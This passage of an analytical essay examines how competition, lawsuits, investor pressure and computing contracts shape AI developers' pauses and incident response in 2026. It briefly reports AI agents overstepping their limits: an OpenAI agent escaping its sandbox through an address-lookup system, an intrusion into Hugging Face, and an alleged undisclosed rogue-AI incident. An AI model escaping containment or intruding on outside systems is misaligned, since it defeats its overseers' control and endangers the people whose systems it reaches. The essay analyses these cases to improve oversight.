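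Constantin objects that no single team now has all the relevant information. That would be a serious fault in a company whose teams each had part of the information before the Hugging Face intrusion. But Jain may be able to combine the reports, and OpenAI said the same month that it was centralising its incident response. The Preparedness team also mainly assessed models, which is different from directing responders during an incident. The reorganisation is documented, at least in outline, but there is no comparable evidence that it slowed a response or that the planned listing caused it.

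A developer could make the commander less dependent on product leaders with fairly small changes. During an incident, the commander could report to the head of security or safety, and a product leader who wanted a run restarted would have to request it in writing. The chief executive could still overrule the commander, but there would be a record of who did so and why.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

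A developer that stops alone may lose customers to its competitors. Suppose that losing customers accounts for three-quarters of the $2 million cost of stopping. If every rival stopped too, the cost would fall to $500,000, and a company that pays for a fifth of the harm would stop when the probability of harm reached 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. This is a reasonable argument for coordinated pauses, but each developer can also use it as an excuse to wait for the others.

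The four large developers that weakened their pause pledges have moved in this direction. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they could support pausing work on the most advanced models. But the Future of Life Institute points out that each proposal requires several companies in several countries to stop at once, on terms they can all verify. The proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing similarly. In his view, the company will host outside evaluators whether or not others do, but wants the rest of its plan for pacing development to apply to the whole industry.

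*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary, links Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment on 24 February 2026 to money, noting that the company raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion in the same month. SaferAI had already lowered its rating of Anthropic's risk management from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The timing of the fundraising is weak evidence of a link, because Anthropic's valuation was rising throughout and any policy change would have come at a higher valuation than the last one. Competition is a better-supported explanation, since some of the new pledges refer explicitly to competitors.

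Most of these pledges concern planned development, but they could still weaken incident response if staff applied the same competitor exception there. An engineer can check within minutes whether an agent has reached an outside address, but she can't find out what a rival is doing with its own models. Decisions under a rule with that exception would therefore have to go to senior executives, and the delay would defeat the purpose of a fixed trigger. Developers can avoid this by keeping emergency stops in a separate rule without the exception.

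Even when a rule is unconditional, someone has to decide whether it applies. After the Hugging Face intrusion, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models involved may have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's policy required a temporary pause in development. OpenAI paused training on its most capable models in late July, perhaps because of the policy or perhaps because of public attention alone.

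Competition law complicates coordination between AI developers. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement between the companies. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit might make lawyers nervous about joint pauses. It is much less of an obstacle to an emergency response, because a developer can stop its own model or warn a victim without an agreement with a rival. Still, a cautious lawyer might delay a call to a competitor whose systems were at risk, so developers should decide in advance what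 responders may share.

### Lawyers and investigations

Anthropic told investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the stopping example, the threat of lawsuits makes a developer more careful because it raises the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for. After an incident, the same threat can make the developer less open. Any admission may help someone who is suing, and lawyers who direct an inquiry can often keep its findings confidential. CrowdStrike, for instance, examined the Hugging Face intrusion while assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers.

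Confidentiality can help readiness because staff may speak more frankly to a lawyer than in a meeting whose minutes could end up in court. But the findings may stay with the lawyers, so that the on-call team never learns what it did wrong. A company could separate learning from legal review by giving responders a short factual timeline within days, while the lawyers assess liability on their own schedule.

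A former OpenAI safety employee makes a more serious claim in a DT Next opinion piece. The employee, who spent four years at the company, writes that OpenAI did not disclose a rogue AI incident separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, even when 31 members of Congress asked, and alleges that it pressed employees to limit their investigation. OpenAI disputes the allegation about employees, and the article gives no documents or witnesses. If true, the allegation would be direct evidence that OpenAI's management obstructed learning from an incident, but it would not establish whether the motive was commercial.

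### Cash, customers and computing contracts

Anthropic can afford incident responders, so lack of money would be a poor excuse for inadequate monitoring. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company had about 5,300 employees and $35 billion in revenue over the 12 months to September 2026. Keeping one responder on duty at all times would take five people. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost about 0.014 per cent of that revenue. The listing and an accompanying private sale of shares left the company with about $230 billion in cash.

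Anthropic told investors that safety work is resource-intensive and has unclear returns, and that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive talent and safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. That figure measures research effort and gives little information about who responds to an alert, but it suggests that computing power and skilled people may be scarcer than cash.

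The same revenue brings commitments that make stopping harder. Since late 2025, Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its business, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that rents chips by the hour can stop paying for them when it pauses a run, but one with fixed contracts must keep paying, even if the chips sit idle. It can reduce the loss by keeping a list of safe jobs that could run on the chips at once.

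Over 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. The company warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with less cautious competitors. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time. If growth slowed, fixed costs could strain the company's cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

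These passages are good evidence of what Anthropic thinks could happen, because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors. They are weaker evidence of what has happened, because lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of. A warning that safety could slow the company down doesn't show that anyone has skipped a safety step to avoid a delay.

Some investors in AI developers also do business or compete with them. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* describes both as customers, distributors and competitors too. They also supply much of its computing power. These ties could help in an incident, because a cloud provider with a large stake has good reason to respond quickly, but they could also tempt the provider to keep a profitable service running.

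Advertising revenue supports an AI unit inside Google or Meta, so the unit can survive a long pause more easily than a company that sells only AI. But the parent company may have built the model into products that billions of people use, which would make withdrawing it more disruptive. There is little direct evidence for either effect.

### Customers, investors and costly pauses

Commercial pressure can also favour readiness. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes treats misbehaving agents as an operational risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of trust among business customers. Similarly, Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that investors want to know whether misbehaving models will stop a company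 from growing. Such an investor could reasonably ask when a developer held its safety drills and how long it takes to stop a misbehaving model, as well as asking for quarterly sales figures.

Not every investor or customer will ask for more caution. When Anthropic filed for its IPO in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's duty to the public might lead some investors to value its shares less highly. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a national security risk and barred it as a supplier after the company refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its technology. The dispute was about permitted uses, not incident response, but it shows that a large customer can punish a developer for restricting how its technology is used, as well as for its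 failures.

The strongest evidence against a simple story of profit over safety is that developers have repeatedly stopped expensive work.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for two weeks from late July 2026 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| OpenAI | Release of its Astra model, in August | A review of its safety practices |
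| OpenAI | Release of a new model, in late September | Poor results in safety tests |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models again, from 26 September | Another escape from a closed test environment |
| Anthropic | Initial training of a new base model, for more than a month | Stronger protection against theft of the model |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus and warned that such measures could affect its revenue. OpenAI's delays came while it was preparing to go public and its sales were growing more slowly than Anthropic's. Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised". The Los Angeles Times connected OpenAI's hesitation to mounting safety risks, and Yeni Şafak reported that the company wanted to see how the market received Anthropic; both explanations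 may be true.

These pauses show that competition does not always prevent a developer from stopping. However, most of them came after OpenAI's failures were public, when another incident would have damaged the company's reputation much more, so it would have stopped more readily. The pauses are weaker evidence of what a developer would do about a first ambiguous alert that no outsider knew about.

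The escape that led to the second training pause is better evidence of how well OpenAI responds to incidents. On Sunday 20 September, an OpenAI agent found a way out of its sandbox through a system that looks up internet addresses. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) reports that monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff did not stop the training by hand until two and a half hours later. This was faster than the first stop, on 19 July, which came more than five and a half hours after the alert. But if OpenAI classed the new alert as serious, its own 30-minute rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

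Parekh gives no reason for the delay. Staff may have been investigating, waiting for approval or worried about the cost, and only the last would clearly be a commercial effect. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing when somebody first proposed a stop, who approved it and what objections they heard.

Researchers could use Anthropic's listing as a rough test of shareholders' influence. In July 2026, while still private, Anthropic notified the organisations it could reach three days after identifying the intrusions. Researchers could compare that with how it gives notice of similar incidents as a listed company. OpenAI, which plans to stay private until 2027, could help them account for changes across the industry. Even a large difference would only be suggestive, because the comparison would include just one listed company and one private one, and it would miss any incident that a developer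 kept secret.
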